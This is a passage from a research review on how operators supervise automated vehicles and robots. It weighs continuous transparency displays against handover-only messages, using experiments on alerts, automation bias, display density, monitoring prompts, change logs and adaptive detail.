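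In each trial, the researchers disabled the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop. Without it, participants were more likely to intervene, both when the vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a psychological pressure to act and to resolve unfinished situations, which the alert relieved by showing that the vehicle was "aware" that it had stopped. A simpler explanation is what participants had been told about the colours. The researchers designed the amber border to draw attention to a vehicle that might be stuck, but told participants it meant the stop was probably temporary, so its absence removed some reassurance. Participants might also have taken a border that stayed green around a plainly stopped vehicle for a fault. The alert was missing only at a vehicle's last stop,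 so they may also have behaved differently because it was late in the trial.

Whichever explanation is right, a quiet console can still affect operators, because those who have learned to expect a signal treat its absence as information. A handover-only console that never shows anything before a request might not provoke this reaction, because operators would not expect a signal. But if the console usually shows a routine update and one fails to appear, operators may step in unnecessarily.

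Long silences had a similar effect. The longer a vehicle was stationary, the more likely people were to intervene (r = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect relationship). More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and one described becoming more convinced of a malfunction as time passed without further information. Some suggested extra updates or a camera inside the vehicle, although Coventry University reports that operators in the project also found too many messages distracting.

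#### When the vehicle's message is wrong

The vehicle's written message had the strongest influence on decisions. Participants helped 92 percent of the time when a vehicle asked for help, and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. Following the messages is sensible if they are accurate, but it makes the operator's judgement depend on the vehicle's.

Suppose that 100 vehicles get stuck, and 90 ask for help while 10 wrongly report a normal stop. If operators respond at the rates in the experiment, they help about 83 of the 90 and, on average, fewer than one of the 10. More than half of the 17 or so vehicles they miss are therefore ones that sent the wrong message. The opposite error, an unnecessary request for help, is less dangerous but still a problem, because operators would respond to 92 percent of these requests.

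Operators might do better than this if the camera contradicted the message, for example by showing a green light when the vehicle had reported waiting at a red one. In some of the staged problems, a vehicle stayed still after the lights changed. But Bogg and Birrell do not report separate results for misleading messages, so we cannot tell from their experiment how often people would notice the contradiction.

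Other research gives little reason to expect them to notice reliably. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes automation bias, in which people who rely on an imperfect decision aid miss problems it doesn't point out and act on its wrong advice. The review concludes that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The crashes on the Swedish test track fit that conclusion, since they happened after a clear explanation of the automation's limits.

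Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when it is performing as expected and no message when its confidence is low. This would help when the vehicle detects its own uncertainty. In a silent failure, it would still send the confirming message, much as the Iowa confidence bar stayed full while the car drifted off the road.

The timer, by contrast, does not depend on the vehicle's interpretation of events. If a vehicle misreads a blocked junction as a normal queue, the operator can still see that it has been stationary for 90 seconds. Many participants said they used the timer to decide whether to call for help. It is a crude check, since a slow passenger and a serious fault can produce the same reading, but it can alert an operator to a problem the vehicle has failed to recognise.

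## How much detail can a display hold before comprehension slows?

The fleet console that Bogg and Birrell tested showed four items per vehicle, or 36 on one screen with nine vehicles. Adding a line per vehicle for each of the three SAT levels would bring the total to 63.

Information density is the number of separate items an operator has to find, read and combine at once. A dense continuous display takes some of the operator's time and attention throughout a shift, whereas a dense handover message takes them in the few seconds before someone has to act.

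### Why extra items cost time

Finding the right item is the easiest cost to predict. In an unordered display, the operator looks at one item after another until the right one turns up. If it is equally likely to be anywhere among n items, the average number of looks is:

looks = (n + 1) / 2

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that each look, or fixation, lasted 0.26 to 0.29 seconds on average as people supervised a simulated convoy. The table uses 0.25 seconds per look to compare four hypothetical displays.

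| Display | Average looks | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items in no order | 3.5 | 0.9 s |
| 24 items in no order | 12.5 | 3.1 s |
| 24 items in four labelled groups of six | 6 | 1.5 s |
| 24 items, with the right one flashing | 1 | 0.3 s |

With the grouped display, the operator looks at an average of 2.5 labels to find the right group, then 3.5 items within it. That takes as long as searching an unordered list of 11 items, so arrangement can matter as much as the number of items. Flashing the item the operator needs works better still, but only if the system knows which item that is, and in a silent failure it doesn't.

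Text takes more than a glance to read. At four words a second, the pace assumed earlier for handover messages, an operator needs 22.5 seconds to read one ten-word line about each of nine robots. If each robot's state changes every 30 seconds on average, the first line has about an even chance of being out of date by the time the operator finishes the last.

Combining items is often harder than reading them. To judge whether a tray will fall, an operator might need its position, the distance to the shelf edge, the state of the suction and the direction of the next pull. With four separate readouts, the operator has to remember the first three while looking for the fourth. A camera image with an arrow for the next pull shows most of this at once. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly argue in their 2022 review that operators have less to hold in working memory when they can see the relevant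 information directly.

A display also takes attention from the main task. Supervisors must look away from the robot's surroundings each time they check a panel about the robot, even if the panel is quick to read.

### Does more transparency slow people down?

The 2022 review covers 17 experiments, the oldest from 2014, that compared less and more transparent versions of the same automation. About half were military. Nine measured situation awareness. Five of these found an improvement on at least one measure, although two of the five had mixed results. The other four found no effect, and none of the nine found that awareness got worse.

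In two experiments with drones, people's awareness improved when they could see each aircraft's past, present or projected flight path, or read a plain message about what it could still do. People planning a joint helicopter and drone mission scored better on SAGAT when symbols showed the agent's reasoning, the expected outcomes and the uncertainty, but their SART ratings did not improve.

In an experiment where people guided a robot along a track, the robot's messages described what it saw and which way it was turning. A fuller version added the purpose of the turn, which was to avoid a collision. Awareness and performance stayed the same, but people reported more workload, mainly on the scale for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Most people could probably have guessed why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so they learned little from the added words.

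Among the experiments in which people judged an agent's proposals, extra information sped up responses in two, made no difference in one, and slowed responses in another, which involved plans for several unmanned vehicles. Some experiments found that people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, and none of the 17 found that these decisions got worse. However, the review excluded technical reports, and Wright and colleagues' report contains a clear case of worse decisions.

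Only four of the 17 experiments tested people with relevant experience, and two of those four tested ordinary car drivers. The smallest had 10 participants. A 2024 experiment is useful because it tested professionals and timed their comprehension directly. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators a system that plans how to avoid collisions and running aground. The navigators interpreted its output in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four versions, which showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

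Navigators had better awareness with more transparent displays and reported no more workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. They may have had to search through more material, or they may have stopped to check the decisions against the reasoning. Checking takes time, but it could also explain why they understood more.

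Busy traffic worsened awareness, workload and comprehension time at every level of transparency. However, the more transparent displays offset the effect of busy traffic on understanding, so navigators could follow the system's reasoning even in complex situations. An explanation may therefore be most valuable in complicated scenes, when the operator also has the most other things to look at. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about applying the result where time is critical, as it is in many takeovers.

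#### Why studies of the same model disagree

Eight of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used the SAT model, but experiments based on it often have conflicting results. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives several early examples. In one experiment, people trusted the agent more only when the display included uncertainty. In another, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Displays with uncertainty were also rated easier to use in one experiment and harder to use in another.

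The SAT model sorts information into levels but leaves the designer to decide how to display it. One team can show uncertainty as a pale red border around an icon, and another can write it out in words. Both displays are at the same SAT level but take different amounts of time to read. Researchers also disagree about which information belongs to which level, and they use different tasks and measures. The choice of measure matters, since SAGAT and SART produced different results in the helicopter experiment for the same people using the same display.

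Researchers usually build these displays cumulatively. In all 17 experiments, the more transparent version kept what was in the simpler one and added to it, so the amount of information changed along with the kind. If people do worse with the fullest version, the experiment cannot show whether the cause is too many items or one unhelpful item. A better test would keep the number of items the same and swap one kind for another.

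### Where the information sits

The strongest evidence that arrangement matters comes from nuclear control rooms, although it is less clear-cut than it first appears. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operators, described in a review by van de Merwe and colleagues.

The first two experiments made the automation of individual components more transparent. Operators saw automatic activity beside the relevant component on their displays, could open dedicated displays for detailed monitoring, and received spoken and written information about what the automation was doing. They responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also found the task less complex, even though they had more information.

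Participants' self-rated awareness, measured with SART, improved in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained what had failed and why, but not in the first, where the feedback left out the cause. A short diagnosis may therefore help more than a longer description of what the automation is doing.

In the third experiment, a more independent agent started up the whole plant from cold. In the less transparent version, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The more transparent version added two separate displays showing the current part of the automated sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a record of past and present activity.

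These displays gave operators more information about the agent, but operators noticed fewer process deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. Their awareness, workload and success in reaching goals did not change.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have had the capacity to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed the automation as well as the display, and a plant-wide agent may be harder to supervise with any display. The component-level experiments also included some dedicated displays, so separation alone may not explain the loss. To isolate the effect of separation, researchers would have to compare showing the same information about the same agent on its own screen with showing it beside the equipment.

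For the stockroom robot, a designer could draw the planned grip on the camera picture or list it in a side panel. Drawing it on the picture lets the operator see the plan and the tray together, while a panel makes the operator look away from the tray and then match the words to the scene. But enough labels and arrows on the picture will cover the torn wrapping that the operator needs to see.

### When one more item undoes the gain

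If operators can't see an agent's reasons, they may accept its advice without checking it. Wright and colleagues tested whether showing the reasons reduces this complacency and whether showing more of them brings it back.

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while looking for threats in the vehicles' camera views and answering questions from a fictional command post. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants had enough information in the map and command's messages to spot the wrong ones. Wright and colleagues counted how many of the six wrong suggestions each participant accepted.

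Each of the two experiments had 60 people in three equal groups. The first group saw only the agent's recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both, and also the number of hours since the agent had received the report. In the first experiment, the map marked possible dangers on the current route but not on the alternative. In the second, it marked possible dangers on both routes, and the agent's reasons listed each danger with a high, medium or low weight.

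| What the agent's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, first experiment | Decision time | Wrong suggestions accepted, second experiment | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 of 6 | 7.6 s | 1.00 of 6 | 10.9 s |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 of 6 | 7.5 s | 0.90 of 6 | 12.5 s |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 of 6 | 8.1 s | 1.50 of 6 | 12.5 s |

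In the first experiment, showing the reason cut the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two thirds (p = 0.001). Adding one more number, the age of the report, more than doubled that count (p = 0.016), which erased most of the benefit.

Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to too much information. But one number adds little information, and people who saw it took about as long to decide as everyone else. They also reported no more overall workload and, if anything, less time pressure, whereas overloaded people would probably have reported more of both.

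Ambiguity is a better explanation, which Wright and colleagues also raise. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of a bomb could mean that the danger has passed, or that nobody has checked since. Someone who doesn't know which may well leave the decision to the agent. If ambiguity is the cause, the result is a reason to avoid unclear items, but it is little evidence of how many items a display can hold.

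People's opinions of the agent did not match their performance. In the first experiment, those who saw the reason without the age made the fewest mistaken acceptances, but they gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and ease of use. They may have been more critical because they could see when its advice was poor. Users' trust ratings would have been a poor way to choose among the three versions.

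#### Facts about the world instead of reasons

The type of message had no significant effect on mistaken acceptances in the second experiment. Even people who saw only the recommendation accepted one wrong suggestion on average, compared with more than three in the first experiment. The fuller map seems to have helped people reject wrong suggestions, as the agent's reasons did in the first experiment. Similarly, in the Toronto driving experiment, a map of the traffic helped drivers anticipate conflicts, but bars showing the car's abilities did not.

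The extra information had costs. Decisions took between 3 and 5 seconds longer than in the first experiment, and the increase was largest for the two groups that also had longer messages to read. People also became too sceptical. They wrongly rejected more than three of the 12 good suggestions on average, compared with about one before. They made no more correct decisions overall, and the group that saw reasons without ages made significantly fewer than the same group in the first experiment. (These comparisons are between separate groups of volunteers who took part in different experiments, so they are weaker than a comparison within one experiment.)

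The fullest messages may also have interfered with the main task. In the second experiment, people who received them spotted an average of 40 threats in the camera views, compared with 48 for people who saw reasons without ages, a borderline difference (p = 0.052). People with less working memory also accepted more wrong suggestions, which would be expected if combining the items was part of the difficulty, but working memory explained only about 8 percent of the variation.

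Slow reading had no penalty in either experiment because the convoy simulation paused once participants acknowledged a suggestion, until they accepted or rejected it. In a takeover, the tray keeps sliding while the operator reads, so an extra 5 seconds that was harmless in the simulation could use up half of a 10-second limit.

### What people prefer and what helps them

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to steer a real robot arm with joysticks while software guessed which object they wanted and helped the arm towards it. Only the feedback changed, and the software made its guesses in the same way throughout, so the experiment separates the amount of information from the way the robot behaves.

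The sparse visual version drew one box around the object that the software predicted the person wanted. The rich version drew a box around every candidate, with a label, a colour from red to green, and a confidence score for how likely it was to be the target. There were also sparse and rich spoken versions, and people tried the arm without feedback.

Participants used the arm for two tasks. In the simpler one, they put bottles and condiments on a two-level shelf. In the other, they sorted three of the six objects on a cluttered tabletop into recycling bins. The table shows which kind of feedback they preferred.

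| Feedback | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| None | 12% | 12% |

The number of people who preferred the rich visual version fell from 13 to four, a larger change than chance would easily produce. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving but did not look at them while sorting. The design of the rich display helps explain this. It shows a box, a label and a score for each candidate, so it is most crowded in the scenes that are already hardest to search. Six objects could produce 18 marks on the screen, while the sparse display would still show one box.

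On the objective measures, the software's guess matched the person's real target more of the time with any of the four kinds of feedback than with none, and the guess changed less often. The four kinds did not differ significantly from each other. People could correct the software after seeing only its best guess, and seeing the full belief distribution gave no consistent further gain. Trust rose significantly in only one case, when people used the sparse visual version for sorting.

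Belsare and colleagues did not measure how long people took to understand the feedback, so the preferences are only indirect evidence about comprehension. The participants were also steering the arm the whole time, whereas a supervisor deciding whether a robot has misunderstood its task may have more use for the alternatives, because a 51 percent guess and a 99 percent guess look identical in the sparse version.

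The results for speech are clearer. Nobody preferred the rich spoken version for shelving, and one participant found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task. People have to listen to a spoken list in order, without skipping parts as they can on a screen, and the software may change its guess before the list ends.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people read explanations of the data used to train an AI system and preferred the detailed versions, even though these demanded more mental effort. They were not controlling a robot. By contrast, Pro2Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* describes interviews and think-aloud sessions about robots that work alongside people, in which short text and light signals made the robots easier to use. People may want more detail when they have time to read than when they are in the middle of a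 task. These preferences don't show which version people would understand faster.

#### Leaving something to work out

More information can also reduce understanding by leaving people with nothing to think about. In *Beyond Information Amount*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 36 people watch a robot sort things according to rules. Sometimes it gave a full explanation, sometimes a partial one that left a gap for people to fill, and sometimes none. People understood the robot's actions best with the partial explanation.

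Zhang and colleagues relate this to a finding from education research that learners can understand material better when they explain it to themselves. For the stockroom robot, a full explanation might be that the wrapping is torn. A partial one might be that the gripper has lost suction twice on this tray and never on the others. The operator then has to infer that something is wrong with the tray, and may therefore remember it better.

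Working out the missing part of a partial explanation takes time and can go wrong, so partial explanations seem better suited to a continuous display during quiet periods, when an operator might welcome something to think about. At a handover with 10 seconds left, the operator needs the answer. The experiment tested people watching a robot, not taking over from one, so this division is a reasonable but untested guess.

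### Measure comprehension instead of counting items

None of these experiments established a general limit on the number of items or words. Bhaskara concluded in 2017 that research had not settled how much or what kind of information to show, and the later results have not produced a number either. The well-known figure of about seven items comes from tests of how many unrelated digits or words people can repeat from memory. It doesn't apply directly to displays, where items stay in view.

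Even counting the items is difficult, because a box with a label, a score and a colour could be one item or four. Software can instead estimate the clutter in a screenshot, for example from the density of edges or from how much colour and contrast vary within small areas. These estimates are useful for comparing two layouts of the same information, but they don't account for meaning, so a decorative border can raise the clutter estimate as much as a collision warning.

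The time an operator takes to reach a correct answer is a more direct measure. A designer could show operators a recorded failure, ask what the robot will do next, and time how long they take to answer correctly. Repeating the test with one item added, using new failures or new operators, would measure how much time that item adds on that display. The test also has to record accuracy, because a quick answer can come from a clear display or from an operator who accepted the robot's suggestion without thinking.

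The test should also include an event that the new item doesn't describe, such as a customer walking into the stockroom. The main harm in the third nuclear experiment was that operators overlooked problems in the plant, and questions about the agent alone might not have revealed it. Wright and colleagues' count of threats in the camera views served the same purpose.

Eye tracking can help locate a problem, but it is hard to interpret by itself. Wright and colleagues note that long fixations can mean deep thought, a difficult search or daydreaming. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to changes in light. If operators look at one panel for a long time and then answer wrongly, that panel is a good place to start simplifying.

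The best amount of detail also depends on the deadline. Suppose that a sparse message gives the right answer to 80 percent of operators who finish reading it, and a rich message to 92 percent. The rich one takes longer, so fewer operators finish it in time. If those who run out of time always fail, the overall success rate is:

success = share who finish in time × share of those who are right

| Time limit | Finish the sparse message | Success | Finish the rich message | Success |
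|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 70% | 56% | 35% | 32% |
| 8 s | 95% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| 15 s | 100% | 80% | 100% | 92% |

With these made-up figures, the sparse message is far better at 5 seconds, the two are almost equal at 8, and the rich one is better at 15. A designer who tested both without a time limit would choose the rich message, and operators would then do worse whenever the robot needed help within 5 seconds.

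## Do designs that combine the two do better than either?

A display can keep a little detail on screen all the time and add more at particular moments. This might prepare the operator almost as well as continuous transparency, with much less to read. Such designs differ mainly in what triggers the extra detail. The table applies five of them to the stockroom robot.

| Design | What triggers more detail or attention | In the stockroom |
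|---|---|---|
| Early prompt to monitor | The robot reaches a place or step where trouble is likely | A chime asks the operator to watch before the robot lifts a tray of a kind that often slips |
| Summary plus detail | The operator looks at or selects a robot | An icon shows that the robot is working, and selecting it brings up the failed grasps |
| Change log | The operator returns after looking away | A list shows two lost grips and a tray dragged 10 cm |
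| Detail on request | The operator asks for it | The message reads "Three grasps failed", and asking why brings up "Wrapping probably torn" |
| Adaptive detail | Software estimates that the operator's workload or trust has changed | A busy operator gets a shorter message |

To show that a combination is better than both pure designs, an experiment has to include all three. Very few do.

### A prompt to watch before any request to take over

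A monitoring request is a prompt for a person to watch while the automation stays in control. If nothing goes wrong, the request ends without a takeover. A two-step request also begins with a warning, but a takeover always follows.

Lu tested monitoring requests in a driving simulator with 41 people and analysed the data from 38 of them. They played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself. On each main drive, the car came to five zebra crossings, and at two of them pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck. On one drive, twelve seconds before every crossing, a gong sounded, a voice said "Please monitor" and a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard. If there were pedestrians, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, five seconds before the car would hit them. On another drive, the same people received only the takeover request.

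| Measure | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Hands on the wheel | 0.38 s before the request | 2.64 s after it |
| Start of braking | 1.86 s after the request | 2.30 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

With the prompt, drivers had their hands on the wheel three seconds sooner but braked only 0.44 seconds sooner. The pedestrians became visible at the moment of the takeover request, so even a fully prepared driver could not react to them earlier. The prompt gave drivers time to put down the game and look up, but they still had to see the pedestrians, decide what to do and brake. Braking 0.44 seconds sooner is still useful, since Lu calculates that this much extra hard braking would take about 13 kilometres per hour off the car's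 speed.

The prompts had few drawbacks. Drivers braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 empty crossings, and between crossings they looked at the road about as little as they did without prompts. They also reported a lower workload, and 31 of the 38 preferred the version with prompts.

In a real car, a map could trigger the prompt, because zebra crossings have fixed locations. The prompt would then work even if the car's sensors missed a pedestrian, so it might help with silent failures. Lu tested such a failure at the end of a final drive, when the prompt sounded and pedestrians stepped out but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said they had relied on the takeover request. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had at their previous takeover request,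 although practice should have made them quicker.

The prompt makes a new mistake possible, because drivers may wait for the second signal before acting. Encouragingly, 35 of the 38 drivers still avoided the pedestrians when the car never announced the failure. Lu did not test the same failure without a prompt, when most drivers would probably have been looking at their games.

The prompt may also never come, because a map can mark only the places that someone has identified as risky. People who learn that trouble follows a prompt may watch less carefully everywhere else. Lu's experiment could not detect this because all the pedestrians appeared at crossings.

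Overly frequent prompts are probably the bigger problem for a fleet. Suppose each of 20 robots reaches a risky step once every 10 minutes and the operator watches for 12 seconds each time. The operator would get two prompts a minute and spend 40 percent of the shift responding to them. If the prompts arrived at random, another robot's prompt would arrive during about one in three of the 12-second watches. Takeovers followed two of every five prompts in Lu's experiment, but on a real street nearly all the crossings would be empty, so drivers might start to ignore the prompts.

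A prompt could also ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In a simulator study that Lu reviews, Gold and colleagues asked some drivers to monitor with their eyes only and others to put their hands on the wheel as well. Those with their hands on the wheel took over faster, and fewer failed to intervene. On the Swedish test track, however, keeping hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded, perhaps because those drivers received no request to act.

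#### Compared with a continuous display

Lu compared monitoring requests with a takeover request alone, not with a continuous display. The Iowa experiment comes closer to a full comparison because it added a chime, which worked much like a monitoring request, to the confidence bar. It is the clearest case of a combination producing faster takeovers than both simpler designs, although the chime alone may have caused the gain.

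Less evidence supports two-step requests. Lu mentions several driving studies that used them to get drivers' attention before a handover, but did not test one. The advice to "check for hazards" in the commuting experiment was similar, because a handover always followed it, and it did not clearly improve driving.

A two-step request always ends in a takeover, so it suits only situations where a robot is certain to need help. If robots sent one whenever they might need help, the operator would have to take over some that could have managed alone. A monitoring request suits uncertain situations better, because the operator can watch for a few seconds and then go back to other work.

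### A summary of every robot, with detail for the one in view

An operator with many robots might keep a small summary of all of them on screen and see the full detail only for the one they are inspecting. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested this layout with 18 students. They worked in pairs, each with a tablet, and had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area using nine real robots. Each pair played four times, with a different version of the tablet's display each time:

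- One version showed no information from the robots.
- Another labelled the robots in the tablet's camera view with their direction and current task, and showed the teammate's commands.
- A third had permanent panels at the edges of the screen, with an icon for every robot and object. A red exclamation mark blinked on a robot's icon if it had an error.
- The combined version had both the labels and the panels.

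The students strongly preferred the combined version. The ranking scores imply that nearly everyone put it first, and it also came first when the researchers took all the questionnaire results together. But the pairs did not score significantly more points with it than with the other versions.

The overall questionnaire result also depends on counting every question equally, including those about what the teammate was doing. On two questions that matter more to someone supervising alone, whether the robots' behaviour was understandable and whether the information was clear, the combined version ranked third of the four. The labels alone ranked first, and the panels alone second. Students also rated the situation as more complex with the combined version than with either part by itself. (The statistical test shows that the four versions differed on the questions about understanding and clarity,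 not that each version differed from the next.)

The combination did better when the operators worked remotely. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) had 14 students play a similar game in a web browser with simulated robots. The combined version ranked first for understanding the robots and second, behind the labels alone, for clarity. Of the versions that gave them any information, students found the panels alone the most cumbersome. The researchers suggest that remote operators could concentrate on the display because they didn't have to walk around robots and each other.

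The remote students did not score significantly more points with any version either. However, most pairs improved with practice and finished before time ran out, so the points could not have shown much of a difference.

The experiments compared two kinds of continuous display with a combination of them. Neither experiment tested handover-only delivery, because no robot asked anyone to take over and the version without information never provided the detail.

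The main risk of this layout is that a problem may not show up in the summary. If the stockroom robot's gripper registers a success while the tray is on the floor, its icon will look normal, and an operator with 19 other robots has no reason to select it. The labels would also be wrong, but an operator who had selected the robot to read them would at least see its camera picture. A timer showing how long the robot has been on the same tray, like the one on the fleet console, would give the operator a better chance of noticing the problem.

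### A log for operators who have looked away

Operators returning from an interruption need to know what has changed, but a live display shows only the current state. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) found that people monitoring a simulated airspace caught up better with a running table of changes than with a high-speed replay of what they had missed. A replay takes time to watch, and viewers have to spot the important changes as they go by, whereas a table lets them go straight to those changes.

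These people were returning to a display they had been monitoring, not answering a takeover request. The study therefore supports adding a log to continuous transparency, but it includes no comparison with handover-only delivery.

The panel versions of the first robot game also had a log, which the students liked less than the icons. It listed only the last three commands from other operators, so it was not much use for finding out what a robot had been doing.

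A complete log would soon be too long. Suppose a robot's state changes every 30 seconds on average, and each change adds a ten-word line. After five minutes away, the operator has 10 lines to read about one robot, which takes 25 seconds at four words a second. For 20 robots, the operator has 200 lines to read, which takes more than eight minutes.

| What the log shows after five minutes away | Lines for 20 robots | Reading time |
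|---|---|---|
| Every change | 200 | 500 s |
| Only the latest change for each robot | 20 | 50 s |
| Only changes that the software marks as important, for example three | 3 | 7.5 s |

Shortening the log can remove information the operator needs. If the log keeps only the latest change, "Suction restored" replaces the entries for the two lost grips, which would have warned the operator about the torn wrapping. If software picks out the important changes, the operator depends on it to pick the right ones. Even the complete log can't include a change that the robot did not detect.

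### Detail when the operator asks for it

Operators could also decide for themselves when they need an explanation. In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) used a simulation with several vehicles in which some people had to step through the software agent's explanation in a fixed order, while others could request the parts they wanted. People who could choose trusted the system more and performed as well or sometimes better.

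In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants who could choose whether to see more detailed information asked for it on 68 percent of trials. Having the choice led to faster decisions than following a fixed sequence, with similar accuracy. The gain in speed is not surprising, because people who could skip parts of the explanation had less to go through. A continuous display doesn't impose a fixed sequence either, so the experiment did not test detail on request against either pure design.

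Tatasciore and colleagues ran a tougher test. In their first experiment, 73 students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from software that was right 80 percent of the time. The basic display showed how much importance the software gave to speed, fuel use and avoiding detection. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each and how it calculated the scores, so a careful reader could find its mistakes. Students had the basic display for 50 missions, the detailed one for 50, and a choice between them for the other 50.

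In two experiments, the researchers found no evidence for their prediction that people who asked for detail would read it more carefully and so catch more of the software's mistakes. Participants chose the detailed display on 41 percent of missions, but they were no more accurate when they had the choice than with either fixed display. When the display was fixed, the detailed version made participants faster but not more accurate.

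Participants in the experiments could easily ask for detail, which appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. In a pilot study, participants had been more reluctant to ask than the researchers expected. A busy operator on a slow connection would probably ask even less often.

Participants asked for detail more often on missions they found difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. This is a weakness of the design, because people can ask for help only with problems they suspect, and in a silent failure the operator might never ask. If advice is wrong in 20 of 100 missions, and people request detail on 41 percent of missions regardless of whether the advice is wrong, they would see the reasoning behind about eight of the wrong suggestions and miss it for the other 12.

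These experiments varied how much information participants had during a decision, not when they received it. The detailed display resembles continuous transparency because participants saw the information without asking for it, but the experiments included no takeover and no long quiet period beforehand.

#### Asking for the reason during a takeover

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested spoken explanations with takeover requests. Thirty drivers each made two journeys in a simulator with a small humanoid robot as a passenger. On one, the robot said what was happening or what the driver had to do, then immediately gave the reason. On the other, it gave the reason only if the driver asked. Drivers found the robot that waited to be asked more natural to talk to and felt it responded faster.

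The journey with explanations on request always came second, so that drivers would know what they could ask about. By then they had practised taking over and talking to a robot, which could explain some of their preference. The researchers also measured takeover time from the end of the words "please take over", which leaves out any time drivers spent listening before then, though that time would count in a real emergency.

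The accuracy of the robot's information had a clearer effect on takeovers than the way drivers got the explanation. With both kinds of explanation, drivers whose robot was always accurate took over faster than those whose robot was accurate 67 percent of the time.

This experiment is the closest to handover-only delivery, because it compared a full message with a short one that the driver could extend. It had no continuous visual display. For the stockroom robot, the results somewhat support making the cause optional, but the tray's position should still appear automatically, because asking for it would take three of the operator's 10 seconds.

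### Detail that depends on an estimate of the operator

In the last approach, software estimates how busy or trusting the operator is and adjusts the level of detail. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built and tested such a system in an online game. Players searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. Its advice was right 70 percent of the time.

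Light armour took three seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen, and heavy armour always took seven seconds. At the lowest level of detail, the robot reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors detected. The highest level also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so players could check for themselves.

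The system cannot observe trust or workload directly, so it infers them from behaviour. Following the robot's advice counts as evidence of high trust, and a slow response counts as evidence of high workload. The researchers fitted the model to the behaviour of 196 players. In that model, a player with high trust disagrees with the advice 2.1 percent of the time, and a player with low trust disagrees 99.7 percent of the time. If P is the estimated chance that trust is high, then after a disagreement it becomes:

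new P = 0.021P / (0.021P + 0.997(1 − P))

Players start with a P of 0.87, and one disagreement cuts it to about 0.12, so the trust estimate depends very heavily on the player's latest decision. The full system also allows for how trust tends to change after good and bad advice.

The software then chooses the level of detail that it predicts will best balance correct decisions with quick ones. Of the three settings tested, the one that weighted correctness and speed equally never used the thermal images. The other two, which gave more weight to correctness, showed the images when estimated trust was very high, to stop players from following bad advice.

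In tests with another 197 players, always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions but slow responses, and always showing the least detail led to quicker responses but worse decisions. The adaptive versions fell between these extremes on both measures. One adaptive version led to better decisions than always showing the middle level of detail, but also to slower responses, so it was not clearly better than that much simpler option.

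The experiment included fixed displays, some with little detail and some with full detail, but the detail always appeared with the robot's advice. It did not compare early with late information or include a sudden takeover.

#### When the estimate is wrong

An adaptive display can misread an operator's behaviour and show them the wrong amount of detail. Suppose a player sees a gunman in the thermal images and rightly rejects the advice to wear light armour. The software treats this as a sign of low trust. If it is set to show the images only to very trusting players, it may then remove the images that helped the player catch the mistake.

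Response time is ambiguous too. A slow answer may come from an operator who is overloaded, careful or not paying attention. Akash and colleagues excluded players who took more than about 40 seconds over any response, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention, but a working system would need a rule for what to show such people. Akash and colleagues also point out that their model does not account for the effect of a display that keeps changing, because they fitted it to data from missions in which the level of detail stayed the same throughout.

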